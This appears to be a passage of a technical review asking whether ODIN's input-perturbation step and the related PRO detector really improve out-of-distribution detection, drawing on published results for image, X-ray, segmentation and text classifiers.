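| Training data | Network | AUROC | FPR95 | Classification accuracy |
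|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Simplified ResNet | 90.5 → 91.9 | 36.6 → 30.2 | 92.2 → 93.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 89.1 → 93.6 | 27.8 → 25.1 | 95.3 → 94.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-34 | 89.0 → 89.1 | 35.3 → 27.6 | 95.2 → 95.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | Simplified ResNet | 83.7 → 83.5 | 55.8 → 60.1 | 70.9 → 71.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 86.0 → 86.9 | 63.4 → 60.3 | 78.4 → 77.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-34 | 84.5 → 82.0 | 59.8 → 58.2 | 78.4 → 78.3 |

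The improvement in FPR95 in five of the six rows is encouraging. The largest AUROC gain, 4.5 points for the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, is harder to trust without repeated runs, because Hsu and colleagues found standard deviations of 2.0 to 4.6 points for ODIN on individual image sets with CIFAR-10 ResNets. Jevnisek and Avidan varied the weight λ from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹ and saw AUROC change by less than half a point. They present this as robustness, but it might mean that the weighted term has little effect at any λ.

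They don't test their networks with ε = 0 either, and the new loss could help even without the perturbation. In their plots, the loss widens the mean gap between the top logit and the others on ID images but not on OOD images. At T = 1000, that gap determines ODIN's ranking even without the perturbation, so the loss may make the network better suited to the high temperature rather than to the perturbation.

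The loss can also be used to fine-tune an existing network. After one pass of fine-tuning on 30 ImageNet classes, a pretrained ResNet-18's AUROC on CIFAR-10 images rose from 90.0% to 99.9%. Its classification accuracy also rose, from 69.6% to 80.9%, so ordinary fine-tuning might have improved detection too.

### Flattening the output on OOD images

The opposite approach is to make gradients small on OOD images. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, didn't set out to do this, but their confidence loss seems to have that result:

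L = E_ID[−log P(y|x)] + β E_OOD[KL(U ‖ P(·|x))]

E_ID and E_OOD are averages over ID and OOD training images. U is the uniform distribution, which gives every class the same probability. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predicted probabilities P match U. The OOD images come either from a real data set or from a second network trained alongside the classifier to generate images at the edge of the training distribution.

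A classifier that gives every nearby OOD image the same flat output has almost no gradient there. Lee and colleagues plotted guided gradients, which are gradients modified for visualisation, and found sharp patterns on both ID and OOD images after ordinary training. After training with the confidence loss, the patterns remained only on ID images. For networks trained on SVHN, the OOD gradients were almost zero.

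That should be ideal for ODIN, but on SVHN, MSP left almost no errors to correct. With an AlexNet (an older convolutional network) and CIFAR-10 as the OOD training images, MSP's FPR95 was at most 0.1% on all four test sets. ODIN's FPR95 was the same, but its AUROC was slightly lower, at 99.2 to 99.3% compared with 100% for MSP.

The harder case was an AlexNet trained on CIFAR-10 with SVHN as the OOD training images. On Tiny ImageNet, ODIN raised its AUROC from 52.1% to 65.6% but slightly worsened its FPR95, from 89.9% to 91.6%. Training the network to make low-confidence predictions on house numbers evidently didn't generalize to other photographs. Lee and colleagues tuned T and ε together on OOD data, so even the AUROC gain may come from the temperature rather than the perturbation.

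### Cosine classifiers, transformers and pretrained models

On average, the perturbation step helped DeConf-C, which uses cosine logits, on CIFAR-100 but not on CIFAR-10. However, DeConf-C also depends heavily on its learned divisor. Without the divisor, a CIFAR-10 ResNet with cosine logits had an AUROC of only 71 to 81% on the six image sets. Hsu and colleagues report no results with the step for this plain cosine classifier, so the step's effect on it is unknown.

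Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) provide the broadest evidence on vision transformers, which split an image into patches and process them together. In *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*, they tested 525 pretrained ImageNet classifiers on images from classes outside ImageNet's thousand, grouped into eleven levels of difficulty. ODIN improved on MSP for most classifiers, but the effect varied widely and some did worse with ODIN.

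The best detector among the 525 was ViT-L/32-384, a large vision transformer. ODIN raised its AUROC by 0.4% at the easiest level and 9% at the hardest. The maximum logit, which needs no perturbation, improved the same network by 10.6% and gave the best detection of any combination in the study, so ODIN's gain is not evidence that the perturbation helped. Galil and colleagues hadn't tuned ODIN for this network, and it might do better with other settings.

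The results for the other classifiers are harder to explain. Compared with MSP, most did worse with the maximum logit but better with ODIN. The perturbation may help them, or ODIN's settings may have preserved more of the softmax ranking. The benchmark can't show which, because it selects the OOD classes separately for each network and score, so ODIN and the maximum logit were tested on different images at the same level of difficulty.

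Galil and colleagues also found good detection without perturbation using CLIP, a model trained on captioned images that can classify images into classes given only by name. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of detection with and without perturbation at a fixed temperature for CLIP or a vision transformer. The 2025 results from Chen and colleagues don't fill this gap because they are for convolutional networks such as ResNets.

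### Which explanations have researchers tested?

Differences in gradient size are the most direct explanation, but researchers have mostly measured ODIN's gradients where it works. Liang and colleagues measured them for three CIFAR-10 networks, and Jevnisek and Avidan for a network they trained to suit ODIN. The same measurement on LRR, or on the ResNet-34s that did so badly on SVHN, would show whether OOD images have larger gradients than in-distribution images in those cases.

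A measurement by Chen and colleagues suggests why the training data matter so much. They perturbed images by the same small step, ε = 0.001 in normalised units, for several networks and measured how much MSP changed. On ID images, it changed least for a CIFAR-10 network and more for networks with more classes. If ID images respond more strongly in a CIFAR-100 network, ODIN can gain more, as it did in the experiments by Hsu and colleagues. But the measurement used MSP, so the difference might disappear at T = 1000.

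Saturation, where confidence is so close to 1 that it can hardly rise, can't explain why ODIN hurt the ResNet-34 more than the DenseNet, because T = 1000 removes it from both. But saturation may distort the MSP results that ODIN is compared with. For SVHN classifiers tested on CIFAR-10, Lee and colleagues list an MSP AUROC of 88.0% for AlexNet but 62.6% for VGGNet, even though VGGNet has the better FPR95 (52.6% against 58.0%). One possible reason, which nobody seems to have checked, is that VGGNet gives many images a confidence of exactly 1 after rounding, and the AUROC calculation handles the ties badly. A higher temperature would break those ties and make ODIN look much better, even without the perturbation.

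There is less evidence on smoothness. Chen and colleagues plotted how scores change around four ID and four OOD images and found smoother surfaces around the ID images. However, they perturbed the images in random directions, and they note that the score is much steeper along the gradient, which is the direction that matters for ODIN.

A score that curves sharply would also need a shorter step. The best ε already varied between networks in the 2017 experiments, but OpenOOD limits every network to the same two values. LRR's 12.9-point loss might therefore come from a step that is too long for that network. A sweep starting at ε = 0 would show whether this is the cause.

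## Would lowering confidence work better than raising it?

If raising the score makes unfamiliar images harder to detect, lowering it might help. Chen and colleagues used this idea in their 2025 detector, Perturbation-Rectified OOD detection (PRO). PRO works well on CIFAR-10, where ODIN had done badly, but its advantage nearly disappears on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. It also rests on the claim that OOD scores are more sensitive to perturbation than in-distribution scores, which seems to contradict ODIN's claim.

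### How PRO scores an image

Let g(x) be any detector score, and let δ be a change to the image that alters no single value by more than ε. The furthest that such a change can move the score is

Δz(g, x) = max |g(x) − g(x + δ)|

and PRO assumes that this distance is larger on average for OOD inputs:

E_OOD[Δz(g, x)] > E_ID[Δz(g, x)]

PRO then replaces the score with the lowest value nearby, g*(x) = min g(x + δ). Finding the exact minimum is impractical for a deep network, so PRO takes K small steps against the gradient:

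xₜ = xₜ₋₁ − ε sign(∇ₓ g(xₜ₋₁))

The search recomputes the gradient before each step and keeps the lowest of the K + 1 scores, including the original one. Each step can change an input value by ε, so the search can move it by up to Kε, further than the ε in the definition.

Here are two invented images with K = 3:

| | Original score | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 | PRO score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
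| ID image | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| OOD image | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.62 |

The OOD image starts with the higher score and ends with the lower one. Its score goes back up at step 3, which is why PRO keeps the lowest score instead of the last. A score can rise when a step moves the input into another class. In the earlier two-class example, suppose an input has a logit gap of 0.05 in favour of class A, and so a confidence of 0.512. A downward step with ε = 0.05 changes the gap by 0.30, which leaves class B ahead by 0.25 with a confidence of 0.562. Chen and colleagues saw many OOD scores rise in this way when the step was large.

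With K = 3, PRO needs four forward and three backward passes, compared with two forward and one backward for ODIN. With K = 7, the largest value allowed in the paper, PRO needs eight forward and seven backward passes.

### Where it helped

Chen and colleagues used OpenOOD's test sets and applied PRO to several scores, including MSP and GEN, a form of entropy that gives more weight to small class probabilities. FPR95 here is again the share of ID images wrongly flagged. Each cell gives the result without PRO and then with it:

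| Network and OOD data | FPR95, MSP | FPR95, GEN | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, GEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard ResNet-18 | 37.2 → 31.4 | 41.0 → 29.6 | 89.8 → 90.1 | 90.3 → 91.8 |
| CIFAR-10, LRR | 32.9 → 26.4 | 42.9 → 19.8 | 91.6 → 91.6 | 92.1 → 95.0 |
| CIFAR-100, standard ResNet-18 | 57.4 → 57.7 | 56.0 → 55.7 | 78.6 → 79.1 | 80.2 → 80.3 |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, near-OOD | 65.7 → 65.0 | 65.3 → 65.1 | 76.0 → 76.9 | 76.9 → 76.6 |
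| ImageNet ResNet-50, far-OOD | 51.5 → 52.9 | 35.6 → 37.2 | 85.2 → 85.5 | 89.8 → 89.3 |

On CIFAR-10, PRO improves FPR95 much more than AUROC. OpenOOD sets its threshold to detect 95% of the OOD images, so the threshold depends on the OOD images with the highest confidence, and those seem to be the ones whose confidence PRO lowers. MSP gains most on near-OOD data. With CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, its FPR95 falls from 53.1% to 38.2%, but with MNIST it rises from 23.6% to 28.7%.

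On the standard CIFAR-10 network, KNN does better than PRO without any perturbation, with an FPR95 of 27.5% and an AUROC of 92.2%. KNN measures how far an image's features are from those of the nearest training images. On LRR, PRO with GEN clearly beats KNN, which has an FPR95 of 30.0%. ODIN lost 12.9 points of AUROC on the same network.

Chen and colleagues expected PRO to benefit from training against attacks because such training limits how far ID scores can fall. If training keeps the average worst-case loss on ID images below L, then the average of the lowest MSP near those images is above exp(−L), which is about 0.905 for L = 0.1. This bound doesn't apply to OOD scores. The networks they tested were mostly trained to withstand corruption rather than attacks, and PRO didn't help on all of them. On the two CIFAR-10 ensembles, PRO raised MSP's FPR95 from 21.4% to 23.1% and from 25.2% to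 29.1%.

### How much did the tuning help?

PRO's step size and number of steps came from a search on OpenOOD's validation data, which includes OOD images. MSP has nothing to tune, so part of PRO's advantage over it may come from this extra information.

The comparison with ODIN is also uneven. Chen and colleagues describe searching step sizes from 0.00005 to 0.01 in normalised units and up to seven steps for PRO, while OpenOOD tunes ODIN over two fairly large step sizes, so only PRO could be tuned to a step that hardly changes the image.

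On CIFAR-10, the listed settings for PRO with MSP are ε = 0.0003 and K = 3. Even if all three steps go the same way, a raw pixel value changes by about 0.0002, a sixth of the 0.0014 that Liang and colleagues often used. On ImageNet, the listed setting for the temperature-scaled version is a single step of 0.00001, which is smaller than the range they describe. With this setting found by the search, the perturbation is in effect turned off, and AUROC is within 0.1 points of the maximum logit's on both near-OOD and far-OOD data.

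Chen and colleagues report this weakening themselves and attribute it to ID scores shifting more under the same perturbation when a network has more classes. If ID scores fall about as far as OOD scores, PRO doesn't separate the two any better.

### Do ID inputs run out of room?

Chen and colleagues attribute ODIN's failures to near-OOD images gaining confidence while the confidence of ID images, already high, stays the same. But at T = 1000, no score is close to its maximum. With ten classes, the top logit would have to exceed all the others by about 2,200 for the score to reach even 0.5.

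One of PRO's own variants provides a test. It applies PRO to the softmax score with a temperature, and the setting listed for CIFAR-10 is T = 1000. If the ceiling were what made the direction matter, removing it should remove most of the difference between raising and lowering. The table gives AUROC for the standard CIFAR-10 network, with the energy score as a rough temperature-only control:

| OOD set | Energy, no step | ODIN, score raised | PRO at T = 1000, score lowered |
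|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 86.4% | 82.2% | 88.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 88.8% | 83.6% | 91.3% |
| MNIST | 94.3% | 95.2% | 93.4% |
| SVHN | 91.8% | 84.6% | 94.0% |
| Textures | 89.5% | 86.9% | 90.0% |
| Places365 | 89.3% | 85.1% | 91.2% |

Lowering the score improves detection on five of the six sets and hurts it on MNIST, while raising the score does the reverse. PRO, which lowers the score, has an average FPR95 of 31.9%, about 16 points below the energy score's. ODIN, which raises it, has an average about 16 points above the energy score's.

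Even without a ceiling, this would be expected if OOD images have larger gradients than ID images with similar scores. On MNIST, the ID images would have the larger gradients.

The comparison isn't exact, because the control is rough, ODIN's temperature is uncertain and PRO takes several steps. The differences on MNIST and Textures are also small. But the CIFAR-100 network shows the same reversal more clearly. ODIN raised MSP's AUROC by 7.7 points on MNIST and lowered it by 3.9 on SVHN, while PRO lowered it by 2.8 on MNIST and raised it by 5.9 on SVHN.

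### Can both claims about sensitivity be true?

Liang and colleagues found larger gradients at ID images, and Chen and colleagues found larger score changes at OOD images. They measured different things:

| | Liang and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Gradient of the log score | Change in the probability itself |
| Temperature | 1000 and 1 | 1 |
| Distance | Slope at the original image | One step for the measurements, the lowest of several scores for the detector |
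| Networks | DenseNet and Wide ResNets | Mainly ResNets, including LRR |
| Compared images with equal scores? | Yes | No |

Much of the apparent conflict comes from saturation at T = 1. In a two-class network, the gradient of the top probability S is S(1 − S) times the gradient of the logit gap. The factor S(1 − S) is 0.21 when S = 0.7 but about 0.001 when S = 0.999.

Suppose an ID image has a logit gap of 7 and an OOD image has a gap of 1, and a downward step reduces the ID gap by 1 and the OOD gap by 0.5. The ID probability falls from 0.9991 to 0.9975, and the OOD probability falls from 0.731 to 0.622. Both claims hold for this pair, because the OOD image's probability falls about 70 times as much although its logit gap shrinks half as much.

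The example also shows why a larger average shift for OOD images is weak evidence that PRO should work. The example's OOD image already scored far below the ID image, so lowering its score further doesn't improve detection. PRO has to lower the scores of OOD images that score as high as ID images, and the factor S(1 − S) gives no advantage for those.

Igoe and colleagues describe a similar contradiction in work on gradients with respect to the weights. Lee and AlRegib expected novel inputs to produce large gradients, whereas GradNorm relies on them producing small ones, even though both methods start from nearly the same loss. Igoe and colleagues' own gradient score, ExGrad, multiplies the feature norm, which tends to be larger for ID inputs, by the sum of p(1 − p) over the classes, which tends to be smaller for ID inputs.

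Liang and colleagues found larger gradients for ID images than for OOD images even when their scores at T = 1 were equal, so saturation doesn't explain everything. On a network where that holds, a small step that lowers confidence should make detection worse. PRO improves detection on OpenOOD's CIFAR-10 networks with very small steps, so those networks probably have larger gradients for OOD images on most of the OOD sets.

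The difference may come from the images, since OpenOOD leaves out the resized photos with artifacts where ODIN's step did well. If so, PRO should hurt detection on those photos, but Chen and colleagues didn't test it on them.

### What random noise shows

A network's sensitivity can also be measured without gradients, by adding random noise to the input and seeing how much the score varies. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) does this with a detector called ROSS. ROSS scores 25 noisy copies of each image, takes the median score, and measures instability as the typical distance of the scores from that median. If the median is high enough, ROSS gives the image a bonus that grows as the instability falls.

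The PRO paper describes high instability as a fundamental property of OOD data, but its own results support this only on CIFAR-10. The instability of the GEN score, used alone as a detector with low instability counting as ID, gave an average AUROC of 70.5% on CIFAR-10, 34.4% on CIFAR-100 and 38.4% on ImageNet. A value below 50% means that OOD scores were usually more stable than ID scores. PRO's gains are also smaller on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, so its premise may fail there.

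This is only indirect evidence about PRO. The noise had no particular direction, and its standard deviation was 0.1, over a hundred times the largest change PRO with MSP makes to a value on CIFAR-10. Stoica and colleagues also didn't compare images with equal scores.

Results for ROSS with less noise make it unclear whether PRO needs gradients at all. At a noise standard deviation of 0.025, ROSS with GEN had an FPR95 of 32.2% and an AUROC of 91.2% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. The published figures are 41.0% and 90.3% for GEN alone, and 29.6% and 91.8% for GEN with PRO. Random noise thus gives about three-quarters of PRO's improvement in FPR95, although it takes 25 forward passes.

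*Gradient Short-Circuit* (Gu, Qiao and Li, 2025) examines the direction of the gradient instead of its size. It reports that the directions that raise the predicted class's score stay fairly consistent around an ID image but conflict around an OOD image. Its detector blocks the features through which such gradients inflate OOD confidence. If this is right, the gradient at an OOD image is a poor predictor of how the score changes a little further away. A long upward step might then raise OOD scores less than their gradients suggest, and it would make sense to recompute the gradient at every step of a downward search, as PRO does.

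### An experiment that would decide

Perturbation helps only if ID and OOD images with the same original score respond to it differently. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) ran a similar test on a related problem, telling a classifier's correct predictions from its mistakes. They applied six mild changes to each image, such as a slight blur or a two-degree rotation, and measured how far the logits moved.

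They prove that these movements can't improve on the original logits unless correct and incorrect predictions with the same logits tend to move differently. To test for such a difference, they grouped images by the gap between their two largest logits and compared movements within each group. The movements separated correct from incorrect predictions with an AUROC of 51.5%, barely better than chance, so sensitivity to these changes added almost no information to the original output.

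They also tested their consistency measure as an OOD detector on 14 CIFAR-10 networks. Its AUROC was lower than MSP's on both SVHN (84.1% against 89.0%) and CIFAR-100 (84.4% against 85.3%). With noise as the only change, it did better than MSP on SVHN, at 91.0%. The kind of change therefore matters. None of their changes followed a gradient, so the result doesn't refute PRO.

The equivalent test for ODIN and PRO would use one network, one temperature and one detector score at a time. It would group ID and OOD images by their original scores, then record each image's gradient 1-norm and how much its score rises after one step up and falls after one step down. It would also record the lowest score over several steps, since PRO might find low values that the first gradient doesn't reveal. Running the test on the original DenseNet and OpenOOD's ResNet-18, each with both collections of OOD images,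 would show whether the network or the images cause the disagreement.

If ID and OOD images respond alike within each group, neither direction is worth the extra computation.

### Images altered to fool the detector

All of this assumes that nobody has tampered with the image. In 2020 Chen and colleagues (the ALOE group, not the PRO group) showed that changes too small for a person to notice can defeat common detectors, including MSP, ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector. Such changes can make an OOD image look familiar or an ID image look unfamiliar. ALOE's training reduced the damage considerably but didn't prevent it.

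ODIN's step does not protect against an OOD image that someone has altered to score highly. The detector cannot detect the alteration, so it raises the score further. If an ID image has been altered to score low, the step moves the score in the right direction, but it may be too small to undo the change, and an attacker who knows about the step can allow for it.

Lowering confidence is more likely to work on OOD images that have been altered to raise their score, because a nearby image may score much lower. Stoica and colleagues found that PRO with GEN resisted these alterations better than GEN alone on CIFAR-10 but barely better on CIFAR-100, and it still failed when the alterations were larger. ODIN did about as badly as MSP against score-raising alterations on CIFAR-10.

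Stoica and colleagues argue that ODIN and PRO are each vulnerable in one direction because each moves the score in only one direction. Their results don't support this very well. On CIFAR-10, plain MSP is also much weaker against changes that raise OOD scores than against changes that lower ID scores, even though it doesn't perturb the input. ROSS is more evenly robust to the two kinds of change, and usually more robust overall. But at the noise level they recommend, its AUROC with GEN on unaltered CIFAR-10 images is 84.7%, about 5 points below that of plain MSP.

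## Does it carry over to tasks other than image classification?

The perturbation needs continuous input, so classifiers of medical or industrial images can use it unchanged. It has to be modified for text and for segmentation, which labels every pixel. The best evidence comes from chest X-rays, where the perturbation greatly improved detection of closely related classes, even though it usually hurts on that kind of OOD data. There is much less evidence for segmentation and text.

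### Chest X-rays

*Confidence-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Berger, Paschali and colleagues, 2021) tests ODIN's temperature scaling and input perturbation separately and together, a comparison that most studies of ODIN leave out.

They trained two classifiers on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. One told an enlarged heart from a collapsed lung, with fractures as the OOD class. The other told lung opacity from fluid around the lungs, with fractures and pneumonia as OOD classes. They also tested a CIFAR-10 network on SVHN. The table gives AUROC, averaged over three training runs:

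| Detector | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | X-rays, heart or collapsed lung | X-rays, opacity or fluid |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 93.9% | 67.8% | 45.8% |
| Temperature only | 95.1% | 67.8% | 44.4% |
| Step only, T = 1 | 96.8% | 84.1% | 86.5% |
| Both (ODIN) | 96.4% | 84.1% | 86.2% |
| Mahalanobis, no step | 98.4% | 58.0% | 52.6% |

On the X-rays, the perturbation step accounts for the entire gain, partly because temperature can't change the ranking when there are only two classes. MSP and temperature scaling should therefore score the same in the last column, but they differ by 1.4 points, so small differences in this table mean little. The 41-point gain is too large to dismiss for that reason.

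The X-ray result is the strongest counterexample to the near-OOD rule. The unfamiliar X-rays came from the same collection as the familiar ones and differed mainly in the disease, yet the perturbation helped far more than it did on SVHN.

It is unclear why the step raised confidence less for the OOD images. Berger and colleagues plotted the network's features and found that the step moved the known classes further apart, but such plots don't explain the difference. One clue is that, at T = 1, the network gave very high confidence to almost every perturbed X-ray, so the step must have changed the scores a lot. Judging by the network's feature maps, the images were about 224 by 224 pixels. That is 49 times as many pixels as in a CIFAR image, and the effects of a small change to each pixel add up. Berger and colleagues don't state the step size.

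They still recommend temperature scaling after the perturbation step. At T = 5, AUROC stayed the same, but the confidence on perturbed X-rays again roughly matched the classifier's accuracy, which makes a threshold easier to choose.

### Shifts that grow by degrees

Park, Hong and colleagues (2021) tested inputs that drift gradually away from the training data in *Natural Attribute-based Shift Detection*. They trained one classifier to tell men from women using photos of 26-year-olds, then gave it photos of younger and younger people. They trained another to predict a child's sex from a hand X-ray, then gave it X-rays that were too dark or too bright.

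They set T to 1000 and chose ε by the ID-only rule from Hsu and colleagues. Both classifiers have two classes, so the difference between MSP and ODIN should come from the step alone. These are some of the AUROCs, averaged over five runs:

| Shifted inputs | MSP | ODIN |
|---|---|---|
| Faces, age 21 | 53.8% | 51.3% |
| Faces, age 15–16 | 69.4% | 60.1% |
| Faces, age 12–14 | 76.1% | 69.2% |
| Faces, age 7–8 | 77.6% | 78.7% |
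| Faces, age 3–4 | 79.8% | 85.5% |
| Faces, age 1 | 80.7% | 90.7% |
| Hand X-rays, 0.8 times normal brightness | 50.2% | 48.9% |
| Hand X-rays, 1.2 times | 51.6% | 54.9% |
| Hand X-rays, 1.6 times | 58.5% | 71.7% |
| Hand X-rays, 2 times | 62.5% | 87.1% |
| Hand X-rays, 3 times | 75.1% | 98.2% |

On face images, the perturbation hurts detection of teenagers but helps detection of young children, and the effect reverses at around age nine. This supports the near and far rule better than most benchmark comparisons do, because the shift grows while the kind of image and the classifier's task stay the same.

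On hand X-rays, the perturbation improves detection at almost every brightness, and the gain reaches 24.6 points when the brightness doubles. Whether the detector should flag these images depends on the application, since a bright X-ray of a hand still has a correct label. Park and colleagues want them flagged so that someone can adjust the machine.

Perturbation that improves detection with softmax scores may not help Generalized ODIN. Park and colleagues also tested the cosine version of Generalized ODIN, which had done well on CIFAR, and got an AUROC of only 43.3% on one-year-olds. They didn't test it with ε = 0, so the low AUROC may be due to the score itself rather than the perturbation.

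### Skin images and the network's first layer

ODIN made detection worse for skin diseases. Kim, Tadesse and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Dermatology Using Input Perturbation and Subset Scanning*, trained a DenseNet on close-up images of skin lesions and left out two diseases. ODIN lowered AUROC for both, from 80.9% to 72.3% on dermatofibroma and from 73.2% to 65.3% on vascular lesions.

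Kim and colleagues suggest that the added noise blurs the features that distinguish each disease. But ε was only 0.0002, and they also raised the temperature to 5. With seven outputs, the temperature can change the ranking, so raising it may have caused some or all of the loss.

The second kind of OOD data was skin photos taken mostly with phones and ordinary digital cameras. Tuning set the perturbation size ε to 0 for these photos, so ODIN used only temperature scaling, and its AUROC was 74.5%, compared with 74.4% for MSP.

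The more interesting experiment used subset scanning, a detector that uses activations from the network's internal layers. For each unit in a layer, it calculates the fraction of reference images from the training data that activate the unit at least as strongly as the test image does. It then searches for the group of units whose activations are jointly the most unusual. The more unusual the group, the more likely the image is to be OOD.

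Kim and colleagues combined this with settings chosen to make the softmax score as bad as possible. At T = 2 and ε = 0.2, the softmax score's AUROC was 50%, no better than chance. They applied the same perturbation to the reference images and the test images, and got these AUROCs:

| Detector | Phone and camera photos | Dermatofibroma | Vascular lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, no step | 74.4% | 80.9% | 73.2% |
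| Scanning the first layer, no step | 41.6% | 50.9% | 62.5% |
| Scanning the first layer, ε = 0.2 | 85.4% | 47.6% | 39.8% |
| Scanning eight layers, ε = 0.2 | 91.0% | 47.6% | 40.4% |

The two rows for the first layer isolate the effect of the perturbation, because temperature scaling happens after the last layer and can affect the first only by changing the perturbation's direction. In these rows, the perturbation raised AUROC by 43.8 points on photos from other cameras and lowered it by 22.7 points on vascular lesions.

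A network's first layer mostly responds to edges, colours and fine texture. These differ between a phone photo and a dermatology close-up, but much less between two diseases photographed in the same way. The result suggests that the useful signal came from how the pictures were taken. A perturbation step can destroy the ranking by confidence and still make that signal easier to detect.

The step may not need a gradient to do this. If ε = 0.2 is in raw pixel units, the step changes each value by about 51 on the 0–255 scale, which adds a strong noise pattern to the first layer's input. Random noise of the same size would have been a useful control. Kim and colleagues also used both kinds of OOD data to find the settings that ruined the softmax score, so the method relies on OOD data more than they describe.

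### Faults in steel

Sergin, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Image-based Novel Fault Detection with Deep Learning Classifiers using Hierarchical Labels*, tested ODIN on images of defects in hot-rolled steel. They left one type of defect out of training, used it as OOD data, and repeated this for four types. They fixed T at 1000 and the step size ε at 0.0012, so they didn't tune ε on the held-out defects.

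ODIN improved on MSP for every type except one, which had only 18 images. There was no test at ε = 0, so the improvement could come from the temperature rather than the perturbation.

Sergin and colleagues did check the premise behind the step, though. In an example from their data, the gradient of the log score tended to have a larger 1-norm on known defects than on new ones. Liang and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-10, whose images are very different. The example is modest support for the premise, because Sergin and colleagues didn't compare images with equal scores.

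Their own detector also uses information about which defects are related. It thresholds a weighted sum of log probabilities, with the most weight on the predicted class and a little on closely related classes. The perturbation step follows only the predicted class, so it can raise or lower the related classes' part of the sum. In their example, this part also favoured the known defects. They argue that related classes have similar gradients on known defects, so one step raises their log probabilities together.

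### One image, millions of scores

Semantic segmentation assigns a class, such as road or car, to every pixel, so a detector can score each pixel separately and mark an unfamiliar object in an otherwise ordinary street scene. Temperature scaling works as before, but on each pixel's logits.

The step is harder to adapt because all the scores depend on the same image. A separate step for every pixel of a 1024 by 2048 image would take about two million backward passes. Angus, Czarnecki and Salay (2019), in *Efficacy of Pixel-Level OOD Detection for Semantic Segmentation*, instead give a formula that adds up the gradients of all the pixel scores and takes one step:

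x̃ = x + ε sign(Σᵢ ∇ₓ log Sᵢ(x; T))

where Sᵢ is the softmax score of pixel i. Write gᵢ for the gradient of log Sᵢ, and G for the sum of all these gradients. To first order, the log score of pixel i changes by

ε Σₖ gᵢₖ sign(Gₖ)

where k runs over the input values. The total over all pixels rises by ε‖G‖₁, but the score of any one pixel can fall.

Suppose an image has three input values, and a road pixel has the gradient (4, 3, −2) while a pixel on an unknown object has (−1, −2, 1). The gradients sum to (3, 1, −1), so the step raises the first two values and lowers the third. The road pixel gains 9ε and the object pixel loses 4ε, although a step based on the object pixel's gradient alone would have gained it 4ε.

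That might be good for detection. Familiar pixels usually far outnumber unfamiliar ones (by about 3 to 1 and 7.5 to 1 in the main test data that Angus and colleagues used), so they should mostly determine the step. The effect is probably limited to the edges of an unfamiliar object, since a pixel's score depends mostly on nearby pixels.

Bevandić, Šegvić and colleagues (2018) point out in *Discriminative out-of-distribution detection for semantic segmentation* that a network is often unsure about pixels on the border between familiar objects, which leads to false alarms. At T = 1, uncertain pixels also tend to have large gradients, so they could dominate the sum. Raising their scores would reduce false alarms, but the same perturbation might also raise the scores of unfamiliar pixels nearby.

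Neither team measured the effect of the perturbation separately. Angus and colleagues left it out because choosing ε requires OOD data, although they tuned the temperature on OOD data. ODIN's good results in their street-scene tests therefore come from temperature scaling alone. Bevandić and colleagues did perturb their images, using a network trained on street scenes from German cities. They report that perturbation and temperature scaling together improved modestly on MSP, but they give no figures.

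### Text and other inputs

A language model receives text as a list of code numbers, which can't be usefully changed by a small amount because their numeric order has no meaning. The model's first layer replaces each code with an embedding, a list of continuous numbers, which the gradient-sign step can change slightly. The altered embedding will rarely match a real word, but the detector only needs its score. Values of ε chosen for pixels don't carry over, because embeddings have a different scale.

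Sound recordings and sensor readings are already continuous, so the ordinary step works on them if ε is in the right units. In a graph, the step can slightly change the numbers attached to nodes, but not the links between them, because a link is either present or absent.

For text, it also matters which embedding the step changes. *Trust The Typical* (2026) adapts image detectors to text by giving them a single embedding of 1,024 numbers for the whole passage. A gradient with respect to that embedding passes only through the classifier on top, not through the language model. If the classifier is linear and has two classes, the step can't change the ranking of passages.

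Park and colleagues tested ODIN on text with a small transformer that classified Amazon book reviews as positive or negative. They trained it on reviews from 2005 and treated later reviews as shifted. On reviews from 2014, AUROC was 38.9% with MSP and 43.7% with ODIN, both worse than chance. The later reviews lay further from the boundary between the two classes, so the model classified them with more confidence than the 2005 reviews. The Mahalanobis detector reached 76.8%.

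The 4.8-point gain is weak evidence for perturbing text. ODIN's standard deviation over the five runs was 3.7 points, and Park and colleagues don't explain how they perturbed the reviews. The results may also contain a copying error. For 2006 to 2009, the AUROCs and standard deviations of MSP and ODIN are identical, even though the two detectors differ in how many shifted reviews they catch at the 95% threshold.
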